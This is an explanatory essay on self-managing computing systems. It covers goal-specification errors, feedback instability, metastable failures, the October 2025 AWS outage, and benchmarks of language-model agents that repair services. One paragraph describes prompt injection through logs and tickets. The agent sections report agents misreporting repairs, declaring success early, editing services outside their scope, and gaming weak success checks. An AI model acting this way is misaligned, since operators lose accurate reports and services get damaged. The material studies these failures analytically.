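1. Self-management will cut the number of human errors sharply, but it will magnify the damage from any mistake in the goals people set.
2. Policies affect a system's configuration and behaviour indirectly, so tracing and correcting errors in them will be very difficult.
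3. People must therefore specify goals correctly in the first place, and systems must behave reasonably even when they have not.

The expected reduction in errors is plausible. Ganek and Corbi attribute 40 percent of outages to operators, and software would take over many of the routine changes where operators make mistakes. But Kephart and Chess don't estimate how many errors would disappear or how much worse the remaining ones would be, and a few severe errors could do more damage than many minor ones.

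A self-managing system can magnify an administrator's error, but how much harm results depends on the error. The swapped weights leave the company worse off than an even split, which is worth 26.8 and requires no policy. If the administrator sets gold's weight at 6 when it should be 9, the manager gives gold eight servers and the total is 29.7, a loss of only 1 percent. The total changes slowly near the best split, so a moderately wrong weight does little damage. Because a few numbers control every server, errors are also easy to fix. An administrator who notices the swap can correct the allocation of all ten servers by changing two numbers, much as altering one curve changed the allocation in Unity.

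Tracing the error is harder than correcting it. Gold customers complain that the service is slow, but an engineer finds every server healthy and the manager at its highest score. Higher demand or an inaccurate performance model could also explain the complaints. If the manager records its weights and the splits it considered, the engineer can find the two numbers within minutes, but only after suspecting the policy. If the policy were a rule that read "give gold one server", the cause would be obvious. Kephart and Chess do not spell out this trade-off: the less a policy requires people to know about the machinery, the more calculation lies between the policy and its effects, and the harder it is to trace a bad result back to the policy.

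### Getting the goal right

Even specialists find it difficult to specify goals correctly. Kephart's 2011 slides describe an attempt to save energy on cooling, which can account for about half of a data centre's energy consumption because operators overcool. The administrator wanted to use as little energy as possible while keeping every part of the room below a maximum temperature. The first utility function multiplied the energy saved by a temperature score, which was 1 if all ten sensors were below the limit and 0 otherwise.

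Under that function, one overheated sensor is exactly as bad as ten, since both give a score of 0. Most administrators would much rather have one. A manager that could not bring the last sensor below the limit would have no reason to keep the other nine cool. Kephart's repair was to replace the sudden drop with a steep slope, giving each sensor a score of:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(2 × (temperature − limit)))

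and multiplying the scores together. With a limit of 80°F, a sensor at 75°F scores almost 1 and a sensor at 82°F scores 0.018. One hot sensor therefore gives a total of about 0.018, while ten give a number so small that it is practically zero. The function now ranks the two cases correctly, at the price of another number to choose, the steepness of the slope.

An administrator can know exactly what the company wants and still be unable to write the function, because some of the numbers in it are matters of fact that nobody has settled. Another version of the function, for example, accounted for the damage that heat does to equipment. According to the slides, figures from the disk maker Seagate implied that a rise of 35°C cuts a drive's life to a quarter, while Google had reported little deterioration below 40°C.

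People who write policies also don't know all the relevant considerations in advance. Kephart (2005) reports on colleagues who observed system administrators at work. Even when a policy looks easy to program, such as "update the operating system's patches every four months", administrators would find many reasons to postpone a particular update, including doubts about compatibility or a system too busy to take down. He concluded that people would have to develop policies by revising them repeatedly, and that machines would have to interpret them flexibly.

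Kephart and Chess hoped that psychologists and computer scientists would work together to find simpler ways for people to express goals, without overwhelming them with questions or leaving them too few options. The form in which users specify only a target and an importance for each class is one such simplification. Other choices, such as how to combine the classes, are fixed in advance.

### What the safeguards would catch

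To guard against wrong goals, Kephart and Chess propose that systems check goals before accepting them, fall back on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior" and, in some cases, inform the operators.

Extra validation is meant to stop goals that are inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible with the available resources. It would reject a demand for twelve servers when there are only ten, but it would accept the swapped weights, because 3 and 9 are both reasonable numbers and the resulting split breaks no constraint. To catch the swap, the validator would need separate information, such as the customers' contracts or a requirement that gold outrank bronze. Kephart's comparison of one hot sensor with ten suggests a better kind of check, in which the administrator chooses the preferable of two described situations and that choice is compared with the function's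 ranking.

Built-in limits can reduce the damage without detecting the error. Suppose every service must have at least two servers. With the swapped weights, gold then gets two servers and the total rises from 18 to 21.2. With the correct weights, bronze gets its second server and the total falls from 30 to 29.7. The limit is therefore worth having only if more than about one policy in twelve has swapped weights, or if a company especially fears the bad case. Somebody also has to write the limits, and they can be wrong like any other policy. An element that "corrects" an unusual goal may override an administrator who intended it.

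Kephart and Chess give the example of an overload, when the system would explain the problem to operators and offer alternatives. That is useful, but an overload is easy for a system to detect because it is failing to meet its goals. With the swapped weights, the manager is meeting its goals perfectly, so it has nothing to report. A forecast before the policy takes effect would work much better. An administrator who sees "gold: 1 server, bronze: 9 servers" will probably notice the mistake at once. Kephart (2005) similarly argues that people will need to see the potential effect of their goals. However, a forecast covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. One based on an ordinary day would not have shown that the trading platform would lose all its servers at the peak.

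### An attacker who changes the policy

Kephart and Chess also warn that an attacker who alters a high-level policy could gain much greater leverage than in a system without self-management. To harm the gold service directly, an attacker would have to disable several servers, and a self-healing system would try to replace them. Swapping the weights only requires changing two numbers. The manager then moves the servers itself, and moves them back if an operator reassigns them by hand without correcting the policy.

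An attacker's obvious target in Unity would be the policy repository, which had an interface for changing the utility functions while the system ran. White and colleagues limit this danger by restricting who may send which policies. One administrator might be able to change only what an element monitors, while another can replace any of its policies. They also recommend, but do not require, that elements authenticate every request. These are ordinary security measures, and they don't help if the attacker has stolen an administrator's credentials. Validation doesn't help much either, because an attacker, unlike a careless administrator, can choose numbers that are certain to pass.

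An attacker can also manipulate the outcome without changing the policy. Unity's arbiter relied on values sent by the application managers and had no information with which to check them. A compromised manager could have overstated how much its application would earn with more servers. Kephart and Chess thought that defending against such deception might require a new subfield of computer security for fraud and the "fraudulent persuasion of autonomic elements". Within one company, there is normally no reason to program managers to exaggerate, but Kephart (2005) expected incentives to become very important once autonomic systems extended across organisations.

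### Goals in ordinary language

Kephart wanted people to be able to state goals naturally, but in a form structured enough to minimize errors. Ordinary language is natural but lacks that structure. An administrator can now type "keep the gold customers happy, even if bronze gets a bit slower" and have a language model turn the sentence into settings. Network engineers call a desired outcome stated without instructions for achieving it an intent, and they call having software carry it out intent-based management.

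The sentence is much easier to write than a utility function, and because it plainly puts gold first, the weights are unlikely to be swapped. But it does not specify a weight of 9 or 3. It could mean a rule (gold always gets nine servers), a goal (gold's response time stays below some limit) or a utility function. "A bit slower" could refer to an average or to the worst minute of the day. The model has to fill in whatever the administrator left out. Some of these choices do little harm, as the 1 percent loss from a weight of 6 indicates. Others, such as whether to add the two services' values or maximise the lower one, could cause a loss of 40 percent.

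Having a model translate a person's sentence into a formal policy adds a new source of error. A wrong policy no longer necessarily means that the person wrote it wrongly, because the model may have mistranslated a correct sentence, or the sentence and the policy may each be reasonable but express different wishes. Bad results are then even harder to trace unless the system keeps the original sentence with the policy.

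A language model may be better than earlier software at the flexible interpretation that Kephart's patching example requires. Given the instruction "update every four months", it could propose a delay because of a compatibility warning or an overloaded server. This flexibility also makes its behaviour less predictable, because administrators cannot list in advance every circumstance that it will treat as a good reason for delay. A security team may therefore prefer an inflexible rule, which the system will follow regardless of any reasons given for an exception.

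A language model receives its instructions as text, and it also reads log files, error messages and support tickets as text. An attacker who can write to one of those sources might be able to plant a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. This attack, known as prompt injection, is close to the fraudulent persuasion that Kephart and Chess imagined, and it does not require access to the policy repository.

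One way to limit these risks is to let the model draft the policy but not enforce it. The model converts the administrator's sentence into an explicit utility function or goal. The system then forecasts the resulting allocation for a quiet day, a busy day and an overload, and the administrator approves or revises the policy. A conventional optimiser applies the approved version, so text in a log file cannot change it later. The administrator has to answer more questions this way than by only typing a sentence, including whether the gold customers should keep at least one server when no number of servers would be enough.

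## When self-managing parts react to one another

A self-managing system can fail even when its goals are right and its components work, because its managers react to each other's corrections. When one manager makes a change, it alters what another measures, and the second manager's response then alters what the first measures. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, explains when such a system stabilizes.

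### A single loop

A feedback loop is stable if a limited disturbance, such as a jump in traffic, has only a limited effect on whatever the loop controls. Overshoot is a correction that goes past its target, such as adding four servers when a service needs two. Oscillation is repeated overshoot in alternating directions. Delay is the time between a change and the measurement that reflects it.

Hellerstein, Diao and colleagues (2004), in *Feedback Control of Computing Systems*, give the example of a web server with a limit on simultaneous connections. Raising the limit makes the server busier only once more users arrive, and lowering it does not disconnect users who are already connected. They write that because conditions change too fast for operators, designers often automate such settings ad hoc and are then surprised when the system oscillates wildly or responds very slowly.

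*Applying Control Theory to Computing Systems* (Hellerstein, Diao and Parekh, 2004) describes an experiment on an IBM email server that ran into trouble when it processed too many requests at once. Administrators could limit only the number of connected users, so a controller adjusted that limit at each step by K times the gap between the desired and measured number of requests. When the researchers raised the target from 15 to 25 requests, the server settled slowly with K at 0.1 and much faster with K at 1. With K at 5, it oscillated wildly and never settled.

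Engineers can manage this kind of problem when there is one loop and they can measure how the system responds. The same IBM group used control theory to choose how strongly a database product should slow its backups and other maintenance when they interfered with customers' work. The problem is much harder when several loops share a system.

### Two managers with the same idea

A simpler loop makes the boundary between settling and diverging easy to calculate. Suppose a web service is ten servers short. Every minute, a manager measures the shortage, which is the error, and adds enough servers to remove a fraction K of it. A negative error is a surplus, and for simplicity servers can come in fractions. Then:

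next error = (1 − K) × current error

The loop settles for any K between 0 and 2. With K = 0.6, each error is 0.4 times the last. With K = 1, the manager removes the whole error at once. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots every time, but each error is smaller than the last. At 2, it turns a shortage of ten into a surplus of ten and back again, and above 2 the swings grow.

Now suppose the measurement is a minute old, so that the manager corrects the previous error instead of the current one:

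next error = current error − K × previous error

Solutions in which the error is multiplied by the same factor r every minute show when this settles. Substituting r gives r² − r + K = 0. If K is 0.25 or less, both values of r lie between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without oscillating. If K is above 0.25, the values are a pair of complex numbers, and the error oscillates. The two values have the same size and multiply to K, so each has size √K. The swings therefore shrink only if K is less than 1, which means that one minute of delay has halved the range of safe corrections.

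A slow correction has the same effect as an old measurement. If servers take five minutes to start and the manager ignores the ones still starting, the limit on K falls to about 0.35.

Now suppose two managers run the service. One monitors response times and the other monitors processor load, but both react to the same shortage, and neither accounts for the other's orders. Each has K = 0.6, so together they correct 1.2 times the error. The table starts from two successive errors of 10 because the delayed managers need a previous reading.

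| Minute | One manager, current reading | Two managers, current readings | One manager, old reading | Two managers, old readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −14.0 |
| 3 | 0.64 | −0.08 | −4.4 | −11.6 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.02 | −3.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.003 | −0.56 | 19.1 |

With current readings, two managers overshoot but settle faster than one would. With old readings, one manager ends up with too many servers but recovers, while two managers have 14 too many after two minutes and are 19 short after five. Testing either manager by itself would not reveal the fault, because each one settles alone. In a real service, the error could not grow without limit because the service would run out of spare servers, but it would then keep swinging between too many and too few.

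### Managers that learn from one another

K stays fixed in that calculation. Kephart and Chess also wanted elements that learn and optimise, and they warned in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that when such elements adapt to one another, there are "no guarantees of convergence."

The strong theoretical results about machine learning concerned a single program in a fairly constant environment. If such a program tries each option often enough, its estimates approach the true values. In an autonomic system, an element's environment consists largely of other elements that are also learning, so there may be no fixed true values for its estimates to approach, even if nothing changes outside the system.

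Suppose two services can each keep their data on storage system A or B, and either system becomes slow if both services use it. Each service chooses the system that was faster yesterday. If both used A yesterday, A was slow and B was idle, so both move to B. The next day, both move back. The data are accurate, and it is reasonable to predict from them that B will be faster, but the prediction becomes false when both services act on it. Collecting more data would not help, but adding randomness would. If each service moves with a probability of one half, there is an even chance each day that exactly one of them moves, and after that neither has a reason to move again.

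Optimisers may also make their measurements oscillate by reacting to one another, and each may mistake the oscillation for a drift in outside conditions. Kephart and Chess reported that optimisation methods that assume constant surroundings had failed "pathologically" in systems of this kind.

Kephart and Chess warn that failure is possible but do not predict it. The two storage users are stable if they happen to start on different systems, and many learning elements may settle in practice. In 2003, Kephart and Chess counted virtually no major theorems and only a handful of empirical results, and the studies they cited for instability were about programs that set prices rather than run servers. Those studies show that mutual learning can go wrong, but not how often it would in a data centre.

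### Overload that outlasts its cause

An interaction between components can also keep a failure going after its original cause is gone. Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Typically, a trigger such as a surge in traffic overloads the system, and its recovery work then keeps it overloaded.

The best-known example is the retry storm. Programs usually repeat a request if they receive no answer in time, which is sensible when a message has been lost. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a service with a nominal capacity of 300 requests a second. A temporary overload delays the answers, the clients repeat their requests, and the load rises to 560 a second, made up of 280 original requests and 280 retries. Removing the trigger does not help, because the retries alone use nearly all of the service's capacity.

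In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues simulated a server that could process 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. Clients repeated any unanswered request every four steps. The server recovered from a small surge. After a larger one, its queue filled with repeats of requests it had already answered. Answering these again delayed newer requests long enough that clients repeated them too. The backlog kept growing even after new requests fell back to 30 per step. In a similar simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue still had not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell.

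These failures also occur outside simulations. A survey by Huang and colleagues, summarised in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and found that retries sustained more than half of them. A collection of known cases can't show how common such failures are overall, but the survey also classed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade as metastable.

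Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Brooker (2021), consider the sustaining loop rather than the trigger to be the root cause, because many triggers can lead to the same failure. If an engineer prevents a traffic surge from recurring, a network fault could still start the same retry storm.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues extend the idea beyond overload. They describe a circle of components in which each would return to normal by itself but can take an action that disturbs the next. The system fails if these disturbing actions keep arriving before the stabilising ones have finished.

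The main case comes from a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending heartbeats, regular signals that it was running, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After some servers crashed, the remaining ones became so busy that they missed their heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep too. Servers went to sleep quickly but woke slowly, so the number of active servers fell before it rose. The replacements were overloaded when they woke and missed their own heartbeats. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed machines had recovered.

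In another reported case, a failed air conditioner caused a server to overheat. A thermal manager correctly detected the heat and put the server to sleep. A load balancer correctly detected that the server was silent, but treated it as idle and assigned it more work, and the server overheated again.

Engineers can look for some of these circles in advance. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest mapping which components affect which others and checking for cycles in which each component's actions disturb the next. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulators and service emulators to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable. Both methods can find only interactions that someone has included in the model, and few load balancer designers would think to include room temperature.

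### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage in its Northern Virginia region in which several automated systems disrupted one another. The sequence of events below comes from AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025). All times are Pacific.

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. Software keeps DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date. One component, the DNS Planner, monitors the load balancers that receive DynamoDB's traffic and writes plans for distributing the traffic among them. Three copies of a second component, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate zones so that updates can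 continue if one fails.

Shortly before midnight on 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it, but ran unusually slowly. AWS gives no reason for the delay.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct at the time but was now out of date.
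4. The second Enactor, cleaning up after its update, deleted plans much older than its own, including the old plan that had just come into force.

The deletion removed every address from the record, so from 11:48 PM programs that relied on it to connect to DynamoDB could not find the service. The automation could not repair the record, because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. Having three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one machine or zone, but all three depended on the same damaged state.

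Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 AM, had temporary fixes in place by 1:15, and restored all the records by 2:25. But the outage lasted until 2:20 PM, so more than four-fifths of it came after they had repaired the original fault.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, failed next. Its management software holds a lease on every physical server and renews it every few minutes with a check that requires DynamoDB. During the night the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It was a metastable failure as Bronson and colleagues define it, because the recovery work sustained the overload after the trigger had gone.

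AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting the management software on selected machines, which emptied its queues. By 5:28 AM, the software had renewed every lease.

New virtual servers could then start, but the system that gives them their network settings had a large backlog, so many started without working connections. The health checker for AWS's Network Load Balancer tested these servers before their settings had arrived. It removed machines from service when a check failed and returned them when the next one succeeded. Repeatedly removing and returning machines overloaded the health checker, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched the failover off, which brought the healthy machines back.

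The load balancer was clearly oscillating, but it is uncertain whether the failure was metastable. The original cause was still present when the engineers intervened, since network settings did not return to normal until an hour later, at 10:36. The oscillation might have stopped without the engineers once the backlog cleared.

Other automated repairs made matters worse. After failed health checks, automated systems terminated servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand, while EC2 could not reliably supply replacements. Redshift, a data-analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, leaving its clusters unusable until new machines were available. Operators restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 AM on 21 October. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that Signal, a messaging service outside AWS, was also down for hours. Virtual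 servers already running when the outage began stayed healthy throughout, and much of the damage came from systems that were trying to replace or reconfigure something.

In July 2026, the outage was still the newest entry on AWS's list of public summaries, which covers only events with broad customer impact. The gaming platform's failure, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues described in 2026, similarly combined quick removals with slow starts. The evidence for it is weaker because they relied on an internal report from a company they do not name.

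### Remedies and what they cost

A rate limit caps how much a manager can change, or how much work a system accepts, in a given time. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and to slow the intake of network updates as the queue grows. Such limits cause some work to be refused or delayed. On 20 October, customers were still receiving "request limit exceeded" errors after virtual servers had begun starting again, and engineers did not begin relaxing the limits until 11:23 AM. A cap on removals will also keep some broken machines in service.

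A rate limit also does not make an unstable loop stable. If each of the two managers with old readings can change only one server a minute, they take five minutes to remove the shortage of ten. They then overshoot and keep swinging between two servers too many and two too few. This is far better than a growing error, but the managers keep starting and stopping servers indefinitely.

Damping makes each correction smaller. With K = 0.3 instead of 0.6, the two managers together correct 0.6 of the error and settle even with old readings. But the safe value depends on how many managers there are. With ten managers, even K = 0.1 adds up to 1, and the oscillation never dies out. A single manager with K = 0.1 and old readings is safe but slow, and after five minutes 5.6 of the ten missing servers are still missing. So a company that sets K low enough for ten managers will get a very slow response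 if nine of them are switched off.

The usual way to damp retries is exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failed attempt. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, backoff eliminated the retry storm but made some customers wait longer. They preferred to have the server answer new requests before repeated ones, which avoids those waits but requires the server to tell the two apart and keep separate queues.

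Giving managers separate time scales lets one finish before another starts. If the second manager acts only every ten minutes, the first will have reduced the error from 10 to about 0.7 by itself, even with old readings. But when only the second manager can solve a problem, the service may have to wait ten minutes for it. Kephart and Chess recognised that managers would not always be so clearly separated, and thought that new control methods might then be needed.

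Farahbakhsh and colleagues stopped the gaming platform's oscillation, in a model of the system, by delaying one action. Their redesigned manager wakes a replacement at once but waits before putting the unresponsive server to sleep. The wait must be longer than the time a server takes to wake plus the time the manager allows for a missing heartbeat. If those are 300 and 30 seconds, the manager must wait more than 330 seconds, and a faulty server stays in service for that long. They prove that the design settles, but the proof assumes that engineers have correctly estimated the waking time. That estimate is most likely to be wrong in a large failure, when many servers are starting at once.

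Giving each setting a single owner, as Unity did with its arbiter, removes the two-manager problem but makes the system depend on that owner. With a single Enactor, AWS could not have had this particular race, but DNS updates would have stopped whenever that Enactor failed. AWS could instead keep all three Enactors and repeat the check of the plan's age as part of each write, so that an old plan can never replace a newer one. This would preserve the redundancy but add a little work to each update. AWS has said that it will fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans, but it has not given details.

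Single ownership also doesn't prevent indirect effects. In the overheating case, the thermal manager controlled the server's sleep state and the load balancer controlled its work, but they disturbed each other through the temperature, which neither of them owned.

Manual override ended most of the AWS failures, and it is the only one of these remedies that can deal with an interaction nobody foresaw. But it is slow: nearly two hours passed between the return of DynamoDB and the engineers' decision to restart the lease software, partly because they were careful not to cause further damage. Operators who rarely run a system by hand may be even slower. They also need tools that work during the failure. Some of AWS's internal tools depended on DynamoDB, so engineers had to repair those before they could continue.

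An override also removes any protection the automation provided. From 9:36 AM to 2:09 PM on 20 October, AWS's load balancers had no automatic failover based on health checks. If a zone had really failed then, people would have had to notice and redirect traffic themselves. After the outage, AWS switched off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, although it describes automation as crucial to keeping the DNS records up to date.

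## What has been built, from autoscalers to language-model operators

Much of the autonomic vision exists today, but it is spread across separate systems and usually goes by other names. IBM's five maturity levels (basic, managed, predictive, adaptive and autonomic) roughly measure how far these systems have come. Several widely used ones have reached the adaptive level, where software makes changes without waiting for approval, but only for one function, such as dividing up memory or replacing crashed programs. None of the systems described here has reached the autonomic level, where business policy governs the whole operation.

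In *Fulfilling the Vision of Autonomic Computing*, published nine years after Horn's manifesto, Dobson, Sterritt and colleagues (2010) credited researchers with many impressive achievements but judged the original vision unfulfilled. They called for a comprehensive engineering approach to whole systems. The lack of such an approach is serious because self-managing parts that are stable separately can be unstable together.

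### One function at a time

IBM built self-tuning into its database, DB2. A database divides its memory among several uses, including copies of recently read data, space for sorting, and compiled queries. *Adaptive Self-Tuning Memory in DB2* (Storm, Garcia-Arellano and colleagues, 2006) describes a manager that estimates how much each use would benefit from more memory and moves memory to where it helps most. The manager uses control theory to set the size of each move, so that the settings converge quickly without reacting to every fluctuation. In IBM's own experiments, it tuned memory about as well as expert administrators. It covers only self-optimisation, and administrators decide which memory areas it may adjust and can fix the total.

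Google's Autopilot does a similar job for a large part of the company's computing. Each task in a Google cluster has a memory limit, and the cluster kills any task that exceeds it (an out-of-memory failure). Engineers who set these limits by hand tend to set them high for safety, so the cluster reserves memory that nobody uses. Autopilot sets the limits from each job's past usage and can also change the number of copies running. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) report in *Autopilot* that unused capacity averaged 23 percent of the limit for jobs under Autopilot and 46 percent for those with manual limits. At those averages, a job that uses 77 gigabytes would reserve 100 under Autopilot and about 143 with a manual limit.

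Tighter limits would normally cause more failures, but Autopilot also cut the number of jobs severely affected by out-of-memory failures by a factor of ten. It could improve both figures because people often set limits too high for one job and too low for another. The averages compare different jobs, so some of the gap may be due to which jobs used Autopilot. The evidence is still much stronger than a laboratory prototype could provide, since Autopilot's jobs accounted for over 48 percent of the resources in use across Google's fleet. Autopilot covers self-optimisation and a little self-configuration, because it chooses a setting that every job's owner used to choose. Google's engineers still decide how to weigh idle memory against failures.

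Kubernetes, an open-source system that came out of Google, runs programs across a cluster of machines and covers more of the four aspects. Its controllers are loops that compare the state an owner has declared with the state they observe, and act on the difference. If the owner declares nine copies of a program and one crashes, a controller starts another, which is self-healing. Kubernetes also helps services find one another and replaces old versions with new ones step by step, which is self-configuration. Its autoscaler handles one part of self-optimisation with a simple formula:

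copies needed = current copies × (measured load ÷ target load), rounded up

For the web service with nine servers at 89 percent load, a target of 70 percent gives 9 × 89 ÷ 70, or 11.4, so the autoscaler runs twelve servers. The manager with a queueing model found that eleven were enough to keep the response time under 400 milliseconds. The autoscaler doesn't need such a model, but a person has to choose the target load and the minimum and maximum number of copies. If the owner chose 70 percent because it had worked for a different service, Kubernetes will still adjust the number of copies to meet that target, even if it is wrong for this service.

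None of these three systems detects and responds to attacks, and none does much diagnosis. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?* that maintainers of a Kubernetes service still did most of the alerting, troubleshooting and performance work by hand.

A survey suggests that this kind of automation is common outside the largest companies too. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2023) collected 184 valid responses from practitioners in 21 countries, and a little over half had worked with a self-adaptive system. Typical examples were cloud services that adjust their own capacity and automated server management. People who use self-adaptation are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so this fraction is not a good estimate of how common it is in industry. The survey does show that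 self-adaptation is used in practice, mostly for jobs where engineers can say in advance what to measure and what to change.

### Language models take over the loop

Diagnosis was hard to automate because engineers could not list every fault. A language model can read logs and suggest remedies without a parser or rule written in advance. Li and colleagues found possible uses for these models in every step of the MAPE-K loop, from turning raw logs into structured data to saving successful repairs as reusable skills.

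Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran an early test on Sock Shop, a demonstration online shop made up of many small services. They gave a service its own agent, built on the language model GPT-4 Turbo. The agent wrote commands, ran them, read the results and tried again if it had not reached its goal. In a second setup, they added a managing agent that divided larger tasks between the agents for the product catalogue and the website's front end.

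They also defined five levels based on what an agent can do rather than how much work it leaves to staff. The table gives the share of checks the agents passed at each level.

| Level | What the agent must do | Catalogue agent alone | Managing agent with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out a simple instruction, such as "scale to three copies" | 100% | Not tested |
| 2 | Break a task into steps, such as reducing response time | 87% | 58% |
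| 3 | Notice that the service is missing its goals | 74% | 90% |
| 4 | Find the cause | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Fix it | 25% | 42% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the managing agent's tasks could involve two services. For the upper three levels, the researchers broke the catalogue program, overloaded its processor or steadily increased traffic, and ran each case three times. The managing agent and its helpers fixed the problem in all six broken-program and overloaded-processor runs, but in none of the three runs with rising traffic, the only one of these problems for which a conventional autoscaler already existed. In two of the broken-program runs, the agents repaired the service without identifying the cause.

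Agents made some elementary mistakes, such as getting numerical comparisons wrong, skipping parts of a task, or reporting repairs inaccurately. One agent, told to bring a service's processor use below 30 percent of its limit, reduced the processor allowance and left the service unable to run. Another tried to speed up the catalogue by editing a different service.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the agents had reached Level 3. This is generous for the catalogue agent, which misjudged the state of the service in about a quarter of the checks. The researchers had also put facts about Sock Shop into its instructions, such as the catalogue's Kubernetes label, because the agent otherwise wasted steps guessing them. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so the pass rates are mainly of historical interest, but agents still need this kind of local knowledge.

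In *Enabling Autonomic Microservice Management through Self-Learning Agents*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) addressed that need with a successor called ServiceOdyssey. They removed the hints about Sock Shop and let the agents explore. One model set increasingly difficult tasks, starting with safe ones such as reading processor use, and the agents saved what worked in a library of skills. Each of three trials cost less than $10 and took under half an hour. The agents quickly learned the catalogue's label but had more trouble learning to query response times. Performance on separate maintenance tasks improved in the early rounds, though the researchers measured this in only one trial. It is also easier to let agents explore a demonstration shop than a real one. Where no spare copy of a service exists, Yu and colleagues would restrict the agents to observation, so the agents could not practise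 repairs.

### How often agents repair a service

Newer benchmarks inject faults into running systems and check whether an agent can repair them. AIOpsLab (2025) has 48 tasks, and ITBench (2025) has 42 in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. *SREGym* (2026) has 90 tasks, and DBA-Bench (2026) has 106 for databases. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has only 20 tasks but tests the repairs more thoroughly. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about 60 faults in an hour, many of them overlapping.

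| Benchmark | What counts as a repair | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench | The alert clears | Under 15% in the original paper |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% |
| DBA-Bench | The database is repaired safely | 17.9%, against 93.4% for human administrators |
| Incident-Arena | The service recovers under traffic, the repair lasts, and nothing off-limits has changed | 64.3% |
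| SRE-Marathon | The service recovers before the fault is due to disappear | 2.4% |

These percentages cannot be ranked because the models, time limits and definitions of success differ. An agent can clear an alert without fixing the underlying problem, by restarting a program that will fail again in an hour or by blocking the traffic that was causing errors. AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards, a test that either shortcut could pass.

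Incident-Arena tries to rule out both. Its tasks run on an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat service, with simulated users sending traffic throughout. An agent has an hour to find and repair the fault. A fixed program then measures the service for three minutes under fresh traffic, restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score at one of its higher reasoning settings, but that score is based on only 60 trials, three for each task. Agents passed about 35 percent of all 3,000 trials, which covered ten models at every setting.

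The agent often failed even after finding the remedy. Of the 1,638 trials in which it carried out every action in the reference solution, 672 (41 percent) failed. About half of these failed only because the service had not recovered. In some, a backlog was still draining when the agent declared success. More often, the agent had not cleared damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent made a further change after the right one. In 145 trials, for example, it moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe.

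This is partly the delay problem from control theory. While a backlog drains, a correct repair looks like a failed one, and an agent that keeps adjusting the system is responding to an error it has already corrected. Agents that made no further changes after applying the full solution passed 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those that did. The extra changes may not have caused the failures, because an agent may also make more changes when a repair is going badly. Moving eight of the models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting raised the pass rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 percent, a gain that chance could explain, and multiplied the cost of a trial by 2.3.

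SRE-Marathon tests agents on a stream of overlapping faults rather than a single emergency, with up to 11 active at once. Each fault disappears after 4 to 12 minutes, whether or not an agent has repaired it. Every two minutes, the agents receive the accumulated alerts and have 110 seconds to act. The score, out of 100, gives equal credit for linking alerts to the right fault, locating its cause and repairing it, in that order.

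A program that groups alerts by fixed rules and then uses a language model to produce a diagnosis and a plan scored highest, with 41.3. A runbook, a set of prewritten rules with no language model, came second with 33.5. It repaired the largest share of faults, but only 2.4 percent. In one run, the coding agent Claude Code identified the failing service but tried two useless configuration changes before it rolled back the faulty version. By then, the fault was due to disappear in two minutes.

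Those results understate what agents can do under ordinary conditions. Tian and colleagues chose the schedule to stress the agents, and they kept the cost of each run below $8 by using cheaper models than the leaders in Incident-Arena. One of their agents completed all three stages for none of the faults at full load, but for 16.7 percent of them when a run had only five faults. They caution that the short runs also differed in other ways.

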